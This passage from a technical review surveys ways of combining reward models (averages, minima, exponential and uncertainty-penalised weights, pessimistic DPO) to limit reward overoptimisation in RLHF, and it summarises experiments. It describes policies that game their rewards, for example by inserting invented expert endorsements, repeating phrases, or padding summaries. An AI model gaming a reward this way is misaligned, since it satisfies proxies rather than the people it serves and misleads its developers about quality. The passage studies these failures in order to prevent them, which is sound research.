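Exponentials now appear twice. The developer first weights the candidates by exp(−n L_j/T), according to how well they fit the comparisons, and then weights their scores for each response by exp(−r_j/τ), according to how low they are. The adversary's weights combine both:

q*_j ∝ π_j exp(−n L_j/T − r_j/τ).

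T determines how strongly a difference in fit counts, and a developer can tune it on held-out comparisons. τ determines how much the developer will give up in case a low score is correct. Ordinary comparisons are little help in choosing τ, because the right value depends on the responses that optimisation will find. The two also have different units, since T divides a total loss and τ divides a reward.

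A low T can still cancel the protection τ is meant to provide. Take the earlier example of invented expert endorsements, which candidate A scores +2 and candidate B correctly scores −1, while both give ordinary responses 0. With equal weights, the entropic rule scores the endorsements below 0 for any τ under about 2.1, so the policy no longer gains by writing them. If A's total loss happens to be 4 lower than B's, B's weight at T = 1 is only 0.018, and τ has to be below 0.25 to bring the score below 0.

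The minimum gives −1 in both cases, but it would also do so if B were a badly trained model that penalised endorsements for no good reason. The entropic rule limits a candidate's influence according to its fit, which seems the better principle, provided that T is high enough for plausible candidates to keep some weight.

### What each combination does to the policy

The choice of rule has a simple interpretation in terms of policies. Suppose a developer trained a separate policy on each candidate, with the same starting policy and KL coefficient. The optimal policy for candidate j is π_j = π₀ exp(r_j/β)/Z_j. Substituting this into the optimal policy for the averaged reward gives

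π₀ exp(Σ w_j r_j/β) ∝ Π π_j^(w_j),

a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses this product to combine policies trained for different goals without training a new one. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) adds that any other policy μ falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the product.

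Both results concern probabilities of whole responses. Multiplying the policies' probabilities token by token and rescaling at each step gives a different distribution, because the rescaling doesn't account for how much the policies will disagree later in the response. The 2026 paper therefore generates several complete responses this way and corrects the choice among them with Metropolis–Hastings, the accept-or-reject method also used for the averaging over subsets.

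The developer could instead mix the policies by picking one at random according to the weights and letting it write the response, which makes the resulting probabilities an arithmetic mean. Suppose the policy trained on A writes an odd response 90% of the time, the policy trained on B writes it 0.1% of the time, and the weights are equal. An even mixture writes it 45% of the time, and the geometric mean only 8.7%.

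The other rules fit the same pattern. If τ = β and each candidate's scores are shifted so that Z_j = 1, the same substitution gives:

| Combination of rewards | Combination of policies | Probability of the odd response |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic twin | Arithmetic mean | 45% |
| Average | Geometric mean | 8.7% |
| Entropic rule | Harmonic mean | 1.1% |
| Minimum | Smallest probability | 1.0% |

In every row except the top one, the probabilities must be rescaled to sum to 1. Averaging rewards is therefore more cautious than mixing policies, even though it ignores disagreement in the scores. Mixing policies still makes sense when the candidates represent groups of people who want different things, because it preserves each group's share.

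The same contrast appears when developers combine language models token by token. *LAPO* (2026) notes that averaging two models' logits, the raw scores they assign to tokens, amounts to taking a rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) combines a model's ordinary predictions with those based on retrieved documents. The geometric mean suppresses any token that either distribution makes very unlikely, while an arithmetic mean can leave it fairly likely. The geometric version did slightly better on factual accuracy and citations.

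### Bayesian reward models with an uncertainty penalty

The variance rule doesn't require several candidates. A Bayesian reward model can estimate its own uncertainty about each response. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, did this with a Laplace approximation:

1. Train an ordinary reward model by adjusting a small set of added parameters (LoRA).
2. Approximate the posterior over those parameters by a Gaussian centred on their trained values. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a small variance, and directions in which it is nearly flat get a large one.
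3. For each response, calculate how sensitive the reward is to each direction. This gives the reward a variance Λ, which is large when the score depends on parameters that the training data barely constrained.
4. Subtract kΛ or k√Λ from the reward, where k is a constant the developer sets.

They tested the method with a reward model of 70 million parameters, a gold reward model of 7 billion, and best-of-K with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward, the gold score eventually fell as K grew. The penalties reduced this overoptimisation, and the variance penalty perhaps worked slightly better at smaller K. In an example from the paper, a policy trained too long on such a reward was asked for an example of a generous company and endlessly repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". This response scored 7.1 on the proxy reward and −0.9 on the gold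 reward.

Yang and colleagues also combined the method with an ensemble. Their formula assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it adds up the members' variances and divides the sum by the square of the number of members. It doesn't include the spread between the members' scores. If three members each have a variance of 1, a response gets the same penalty whether they score it 4, 4 and 4 or 5, 4 and −3. A developer who also wants to penalise disagreement has to add a term for the spread.

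*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small output networks on a shared language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, random dropout, and a Bayesian linear output layer. With the Bayesian layer, a response with features z has variance zᵀH⁻¹z, where H adds up the feature differences between the paired responses in the training data, so uncertainty is high for features that rarely differed within a pair. The score rewarded confident correct rankings and penalised confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy optimisation, so its results don't establish which estimates would remain reliable on responses that a policy has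 found by exploiting the reward.

Other successors use Bayesian methods but don't make a penalty their main defence. The non-negative model by Duan and colleagues relies on its priors to suppress spurious factors. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a random variable and infers its posterior from a few examples given at test time, which lets a user steer the reward.

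### A separate worst case for each response

The rules so far allow a different worst case for each response. A developer could instead choose a single worst-case reward model for the whole policy, but this works less well. Ono and colleagues prove that when the worst-case model can differ only in its final layer, this method lowers the objective by an amount that depends only on the average features of the policy's responses. It therefore doesn't distinguish responses with reliable scores from those whose scores could easily be wrong.

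Their alternative calculates how far the final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. This is |A|/d, where A is the advantage and d is the distance of the response's features from the average for that prompt. Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − εd/|A|, where ε is the size of change the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.03, an advantage of 0.5 keeps 94% of its effect if d = 1 and 40% if d = 10. If d = 20, the multiplier is negative, which reverses the update.

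The method needs only one reward model and adds almost no computation. In a summarisation test, a policy of 1 billion parameters trained with the method won 60% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 21% when trained the same way without it. With a different policy of 1.5 billion parameters, the method made no difference (66% against 67%). Ono and colleagues used a gold reward both to judge these comparisons and to choose the settings for every method. When the KL coefficient was very small, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

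### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, treating β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward. Overoptimisation occurs in DPO too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO. The method splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more conservative loss. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the smallest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction for each prompt.

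Adding up these minima over all possible responses is infeasible, but we can still sample from the resulting distribution. Leaving the correction aside, the procedure draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the smallest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the probability the drawing policy gives it. In the earlier example, A's policy would propose the odd response 90% of the time, but the procedure would accept it only once in 900 proposals. It would need about ten draws on average to produce an answer. Sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" if the sampling exceeds a limit.

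Their theorem bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy π*, based on how well the data cover π*. For a single prompt, coverage is measured by Σ π*(y)²/π_data(y), where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. If π* always writes the same response, and that response makes up 10% of the data, the value is 10. Bounds for ordinary DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, which is 100,000 if some response occurs once in 100,000 draws. With pessimism, the bound no longer depends on responses that nobody wants the policy to write.

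The theorem covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful limit on the error of a real language model. The theorem also requires many policies, for example 43 with 100 prompts, 10 possible responses and 95% confidence.

In practice, two or three policies were enough, and adding more eventually made the results worse for the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had less data to learn from. Barla and colleagues measured how often the trained policy beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a general instruction benchmark. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes over the data and then declined sharply, while the pessimistic version levelled off. At its best point, the pessimistic version won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. The better of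 two other pessimistic variants of DPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. These experiments mostly used a faster token-by-token approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. Neither of those variants combined several policies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of using an ensemble.

### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic rule also penalises good but unusual responses. Suppose the alternative to the disputed response is a familiar one that all three candidates score 3. The average and the entropic rule at τ = 5 choose the disputed response, while the entropic rule at τ = 1 and the minimum choose the familiar one. Choosing the familiar response loses 2 points if the disputed one is really worth 5 and saves 6 if it is really worth −3. The familiar response is therefore the better choice on average when the probability that the low score is right exceeds 25%.

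The low-scoring candidate's weight of only 10% is weaker evidence against caution than it seems, because the weight reflects ordinary comparisons and an optimiser has since searched for responses that the other candidates overrate. Among the responses it finds, the low score could be right much more often than 10% of the time. This is the best argument for pessimism, and it also implies that the right τ depends on how hard the developer optimises.

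The minimum gives lower scores as the developer adds candidates. If the candidates' errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the lowest of two scores is on average 0.56 below the truth, the lowest of five 1.16 below, and the lowest of ten 1.54 below. This gap is proportional to the standard deviation, so taking the minimum mainly lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

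*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that training reasoning models more conservatively on fixed data amplified reward hacking when they later learned online. This conservatism differs from lowering uncertain rewards, but the result is a reason to test cautious methods throughout training.

None of the rules penalises errors that the models share, because shared errors cause no disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the necessary assumption that the expected size of the reward's error has an upper limit that rises with uncertainty, measured by disagreement among models and among annotators. An error shared by all the candidate models and most annotators can violate this assumption. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators.

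## Experiments with single, averaged and weighted reward models

No published experiment appears to have optimised policies against both an exponentially weighted average of reward models and the single best-fitting model, then compared the results. Such a test would compute the weights on held-out comparisons at a temperature chosen in advance, train one policy on each reward, and evaluate both policies using human judges or a gold reward. The existing evidence is indirect. Several teams have optimised policies against equal-weight averages, which are the limit of exponential weighting at high temperature if the prior is uniform. A few have tried unequal weights but set them in other ways.

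### Equal averages against single models

Paul Christiano and colleagues averaged the rewards of several models in 2017, in early work on RLHF. In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a protection against overoptimisation in language models. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on preferences from a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against single members of the ensemble, the equal average, the minimum and the variance rule, first with clean labels and then with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

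Under best-of-K with up to 12,500 responses, all three combinations beat the single models. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the equal average still overoptimised at large K, while the minimum and the variance rule did not.

PPO was harder to protect from overoptimisation. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that quality fell. The equal average let the policy exploit individual members. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the equal average, but only by about 20% under the variance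 rule.

The single-model results in these PPO comparisons are means over the five members, so they show what a developer would get on average by picking one at random. Picking the best-fitting model would probably give similar results when the candidates differ only in their seeds, because small differences in fit are mostly luck. The means would be a poor estimate of what selection achieves when the candidates differ in quality.

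Later work found similar gains with ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters to one model with three output heads. Both reached about the same gold reward under PPO and did better than an ordinary single model. This is a little surprising if the benefit comes from independent errors, since the three heads share every layer below the last. *DMoERM* (2024) reported less encouraging results for standard ensembles. On a role-play task, the ensemble methods it used for comparison all overoptimised to some degree under best-of-K, while its own mixture of specialised components remained stable beyond K = 8,000.

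### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on preferences from human annotators, where shared errors are more likely than with randomly flipped labels. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members came from different pretraining runs. In the other, they shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

Before any ensemble policies were trained, one reward model chose the best of several responses and the others scored its choice, to test how far errors depended on pretraining. Models from the same pretraining run gave that choice clearly higher scores than models from other runs did. The gap remained as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models from the same pretraining run therefore tend to share mistakes, and averaging them removes less error than would be expected from their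 number.

The policy results showed the same pattern. Both kinds of ensemble did better than individual reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised best. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members. Because this model's errors could resemble those of the ensemble members, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses.

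Neither ensemble stopped reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured overall quality. The assistant trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, a single member gave a good score to an off-topic reply, but the other members' scores outweighed it. In another, every member gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question, so no set of non-negative weights could have produced a bad score.

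The two 2023 papers report different results for the minimum. It did well in Coste and colleagues' experiments, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Differences in the labels may explain part of this. Randomly flipped labels give each reward model different mistakes to memorise, and taking the minimum is a good way to filter out mistakes that only some models make. Annotators with similar tastes produce mistakes that all the models learn, so taking the minimum filters out fewer mistakes but still lowers the scores of good unfamiliar responses.

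### Parameter averaging against the best single model

WARM is closer to the question than the experiments above because it compares an average with a selected model. Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on summaries labelled by a large language model and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 separate comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the most accurate model and others on models made by averaging the parameters of the top two, the top six or all ten.

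The policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against the one trained on the best single model. Ramé and colleagues selected that single model using the 92,000 comparisons, which included summaries from policies that had already gone through RLHF. They therefore chose it partly for its accuracy on the kind of text that optimisation produces, an advantage that ordinary held-out data wouldn't give it.

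The exact figure may overstate the advantage of averaging, because the judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data. Ramé and colleagues also chose the checkpoint at which the policy trained on the average beat the starting policy most often, in 99.8% of comparisons. But they report that policies trained on averages did better over a wide range of training steps, including when the average contained only two models, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice of checkpoint.

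Averaging all ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models were too inaccurate to help. This is some evidence for giving worse-fitting models less weight, although leaving them out achieves the same thing.

It's less clear that the result applies to averaged rewards. When Ramé and colleagues averaged the rewards of two models, the policy exploited them early in training and reached a much lower control reward, as measured by a larger, separately pretrained reward model, than when they averaged the two models' parameters. They offer a simplified model of the difference, in which each training run learns a feature with probability p. If the developer averages very many models, the feature's weight is proportional to p in averaged rewards and to p² in a network with averaged parameters. With averaged rewards, a feature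 that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 4.5 times as much as a quirk that 20% learn. With averaged parameters, it counts about 20 times as much.

The results of a test with 25% of the training labels swapped fit this account. The parameter average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the reward average and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. But a feature that every run learns, such as a preference for long summaries, keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues expect WARM to retain that kind of bias.

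### Repeated rounds of training

The experiments described so far used reward models that were trained once. A developer who collects new comparisons after each round of policy training accumulates reward models and has to decide what to do with the older ones. Wolf and colleagues tested ways of handling the older models over four rounds, with eight random seeds for most methods. In each round, they sampled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, labelled them with a gold reward, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

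The experiments compared the newest reward model alone, the equal average of the rewards from all models so far, the minimum of those rewards, and a network with averaged parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the equal average was not significantly better than the newest model alone. The parameter average differed from the other methods only at intermediate KL distances, so the large advantage that Ramé and colleagues found did not reappear. Retraining a single reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best.

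By the fourth round, equal weights give three quarters of the total to models that were never trained on responses from the latest policy. Exponential weights computed on the newest comparisons would probably shift weight away from these outdated models, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test that. To use the formula fairly, the developer would also have to hold back some of those comparisons from the newest model's training.

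With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, the equal average and the minimum improved substantially and nearly matched retraining on all the data by the fourth round. How the reward models were combined mattered less than whether each round restarted from the original policy. Restarting was the most reliable method, while policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor struggled to recover even with a better reward model in a later round.

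### Weights from accuracy or confidence

The few tests of unequal weights differ mainly in what the weights depend on. *BaseReward* used 1,000 preference pairs from its training datasets to weight two reward models, one based on Qwen2.5-VL and the other on InternVL3. The weights came either from each model's accuracy on these pairs or from its average confidence margin. Average accuracies in per cent were:

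| | Image-and-text benchmarks | Text-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL model alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 model alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Weights from accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Weights from confidence | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Equal weights | 82.6 | 80.7 |

Equal weights did better than either set of fitted weights. The equally weighted average also beat both single models on images and text together, but on text alone it did slightly worse than the InternVL3 model. Picking the better model for each kind of task would have done almost as well as the average, with half the computation.

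The result for accuracy weights is puzzling. Weights proportional to accuracy should be almost equal, yet the two methods differ by 3.1 points on text. The normalisation may have made the weights more unequal than simple proportions would, or the models' scores may have been on different scales. Confidence weights are sensitive to scale, because a model with inflated scores has larger gaps between them and so gets more weight, even though its scores already dominate the average.

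This comparison measured only accuracy on fixed benchmarks, without optimising a policy against the weighted scores. It is therefore evidence against two simple weighting schemes as predictors, but it does not show how well they resist exploitation.

### Weights from the quality of trained models

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, did train models on weighted ensembles, for image inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. Their basic ensemble combines nine public reward models:

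1. The inpainting model generates 16 versions of each picture.
2. Each reward model ranks the versions.
3. The version with the best average rank becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example.
4. The inpainting model trains on these pairs with DPO.

To set unequal weights, Yuan and colleagues first trained the inpainting model on each reward model separately and asked GPT-4 to score the results out of 100. In the linear version, each reward model's weight was proportional to the score of the inpainting model trained on it. In the other version, they passed these weights through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. The softmax has the same form as exponential weights, but its input was the quality of the trained inpainting model, whereas exponential weights use how well each reward model fits preferences.

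They applied the method to two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4's scores after training were:

| | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Linear weights | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Softmax weights | 83.1 | 88.1 |
| Equal weights without the weakest reward model | 83.7 | 89.0 |

The gains for BrushNet are smaller than the variation between repeated GPT-4 evaluations, which had a standard deviation of 0.9. For FLUX.1 Fill the standard deviation was 0.3, so evaluation noise alone probably doesn't explain the linear version's gain of 1.6. The weights probably don't explain it either, because the nine GPT-4 scores used to set them ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7 on the main benchmark. The linear weights therefore ranged from 0.1107 to 0.1118, compared with 0.1111 for equal weights, and such small differences would rarely change which picture has the best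 average rank. Random variation between training runs seems a more likely cause.

The softmax could have changed the weights much more, depending on how Yuan and colleagues scaled its inputs. It would give one reward model, PickScore, 54% of the weight for BrushNet if applied directly to the main benchmark's scores, but would leave the weights almost equal if applied to weights that already sum to one.

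GPT-4 also judged the final models, so any quirk in its preferences could have affected both the weights and the evaluation. Yuan and colleagues warn that these weighting schemes "remain overly simple and may further exacerbate reward hacking". In a later version of the ensemble, training did amplify biases that the reward models share. The team compensated by giving more weight to CLIPScore and Perception, two models that they had found to be unreliable evaluators. Weighting by fit would probably have given these two models less weight.

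### Weights tuned on true quality

If a developer can measure true quality on a few prompts, they can tune the weights to improve it directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested this on school mathematics problems with four small language models. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored every answer by the average log-probability they gave to its tokens. The method started with equal weights and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the share of correct answers on 200 calibration problems. It then chose among answers to 1,119 other problems. The method changes only which answer the system returns and does not train a policy.

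Averaged over different numbers of answers, the percentages correct were:

| Model that wrote the answers | One random answer | Equal weights | Strongest simple rule | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The simple rules picked the answer with the highest score from one of the models, or with the highest sum of scores. For each row, the table gives the best of these rules, though a developer could only find out afterwards which one that was. Tuned weights still did better in three rows out of four.

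Equal weights did clearly worse than the strongest simple rule in the same three rows. The four models differed widely in quality, and three weak scorers can outweigh a strong one. When Gemma wrote the answers, the tuned weights were about −0.04 for Gemma, 2.6 for Qwen2, 10.2 for Qwen3 and 33.9 for Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5 had almost three quarters of the total weight, which is much closer to selecting one model than to averaging all four equally.

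The method can also use negative weights. In another experiment, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combined a vision-language model with an artificial reward, whose error rate they controlled, to answer multiple-choice science questions. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the best weight was negative because a high reward had become a sign of a wrong answer. Exponential weights can't reverse a misleading candidate's influence in this way, but they can reduce it to almost nothing.

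Calibration at this scale requires knowing the true quality of up to 200 answers to each of 200 problems, or up to 40,000 judgements. A program can check that many numerical answers in moments. Human judgements of open-ended responses would cost far more, and a developer who had 40,000 of them could also use them to train a better reward model.

### Weights fitted inside one reward model

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, come nearest to fitting weights on preferences and then training a policy. Their candidates are parts of a single reward model. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of its layers and train them together on preference data. One expert handles every input, and a router sends each token to some of the other seven. They then merge all eight into one by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The expert that handles every input gets a fixed weight of 0.75, and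 a softmax divides the remaining 0.25 among the other seven.

Fu and Xue set the seven weights by adjusting the softmax's inputs with gradient steps on 1,000 preference pairs from the training set. This is closer to stacking than to exponential weighting, because the weights depend on how the merged model performs rather than on each expert's own loss. The adjustment must also have been very small, because it ran for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With a standard optimiser, each input would move by about 0.02 at most, so no expert's weight could exceed another's by more than about 4%, and the method tested was in effect a nearly equal average of the seven experts.

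They trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps and measured the gold reward with a 13-billion-parameter model. With four or six of the seven experts active during reward model training, the merged model generally led to a higher gold reward than WARM or combining four separate reward models by the mean, the minimum or the variance rule. The gold reward still declined somewhat after its peak.

The results depended on the fixed weight of the first expert. With six experts active and a weight of 0.1, the gold reward fell late in training while the merged model's own score rose. Of the four values tested, 0.5 gave the highest gold reward at the end, 0.75 gave the highest peak and 0.9 gave the lowest final result. Weights can therefore influence overoptimisation. But Fu and Xue found the best values by looking at the gold reward, and they might have chosen different ones based on the fit to preferences.

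### Whether a better fit leads to a better policy

Selection and exponential weights both rely on fit to identify good reward models. Earlier sections described reward models of nearly equal accuracy that trained very different policies. They also described how *RewardBench 2* found that accuracy predicted best-of-16 results well but PPO results poorly. In the inpainting experiments, the best reward model depends on the model being trained.

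Yuan and colleagues asked volunteers to judge 500 pairs of pictures and measured how often four of the reward models agreed with them. They had also trained both inpainting models on each of these reward models separately. The last two columns give GPT-4's scores after that training:

| Reward model | Agreement with volunteers | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 82% | 79.9 | 84.7 |
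| PickScore | 80% | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Aesthetic | 80% | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| ImageReward | 77% | 80.3 | 84.2 |

HPSv2 agreed with people most often, but of these four it gave the worst result for BrushNet and the best for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its bias towards bright light, vivid colours and intricate detail. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training on HPSv2 made them garish. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plainer, so the same bias improved them. A measure of fit on a fixed set of pictures would give HPSv2 the same rank for both models, so it could not be correct for both.

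The differences in agreement are small compared with the sampling error of nearly two points on each figure, so selection might have picked HPSv2 or PickScore by luck. For BrushNet, that choice would have changed the final score by 2.8 points. The ensemble of all nine reward models scored 82.2 for BrushNet and 84.6 for FLUX.1 Fill under the same training settings. Both scores were slightly below those of the best single model, but a developer using the ensemble wouldn't have needed to know which model was best.

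Fu and Xue found a similar mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and how well it held up during training. With six experts active, merging them made the reward model more accurate on all three preference benchmarks. During PPO, the gold reward reached a higher peak with the merged model but then declined, while with separate experts it generally kept rising. The merged model would therefore be preferable if training stopped at the peak, but might not be if training continued.

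Fit still seems useful for excluding clearly inferior reward models. The four least accurate reward models added nothing to the peak quality of WARM, and dropping the weakest reward model from the inpainting ensemble appeared to help. But neither result supports putting nearly all the weight on the best-fitting one when several good candidates fit almost equally well, as exponential weights do at T = 1 with a few thousand comparisons.

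### What a direct test would need

Existing experiments mostly cover the two ends of the temperature scale. In the earlier example of three models that fit almost equally well, a temperature of 20 spreads the weight fairly evenly, so experiments with equal averages are a reasonable guide. At a temperature of 1, the first model has nearly all the weight, so experiments with single models are a better guide.

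Results at intermediate temperatures can't simply be interpolated, because exploitation can begin abruptly. In the earlier example of invented expert endorsements, which candidate A overrates and candidate B scores correctly, the weighted average rewards the endorsements whenever A's weight exceeds one third. If a small change in temperature moves A's weight across that threshold, it could determine whether strong optimisation fills every answer with endorsements.

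A direct test should use the candidate with the lowest held-out log loss as its single-model baseline. None of the policy experiments did this. For their baselines, Coste and colleagues averaged the results of all the individual members, Ramé and colleagues chose the model by accuracy on text that included the output of trained policies, and Wolf and colleagues used the newest model. Since luck partly determines which candidate fits best, the test should also repeat the procedure with different held-out samples. It should include candidates from several pretraining runs, because candidates with the same errors would produce similar results at every temperature.

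Measuring the difference could take many comparisons. If judges preferred one policy in 79% of comparisons, as in WARM, about two dozen independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. At T = 1, the average is so close to the selected model that judges might prefer one policy only 52% of the time, and detecting that with 80% probability takes about 4,900 comparisons. Variation between training runs would increase this number. The judges should be people, or a model that doesn't share the candidates' training data, since a gold reward model trained on the same preferences may score the same mistakes highly.
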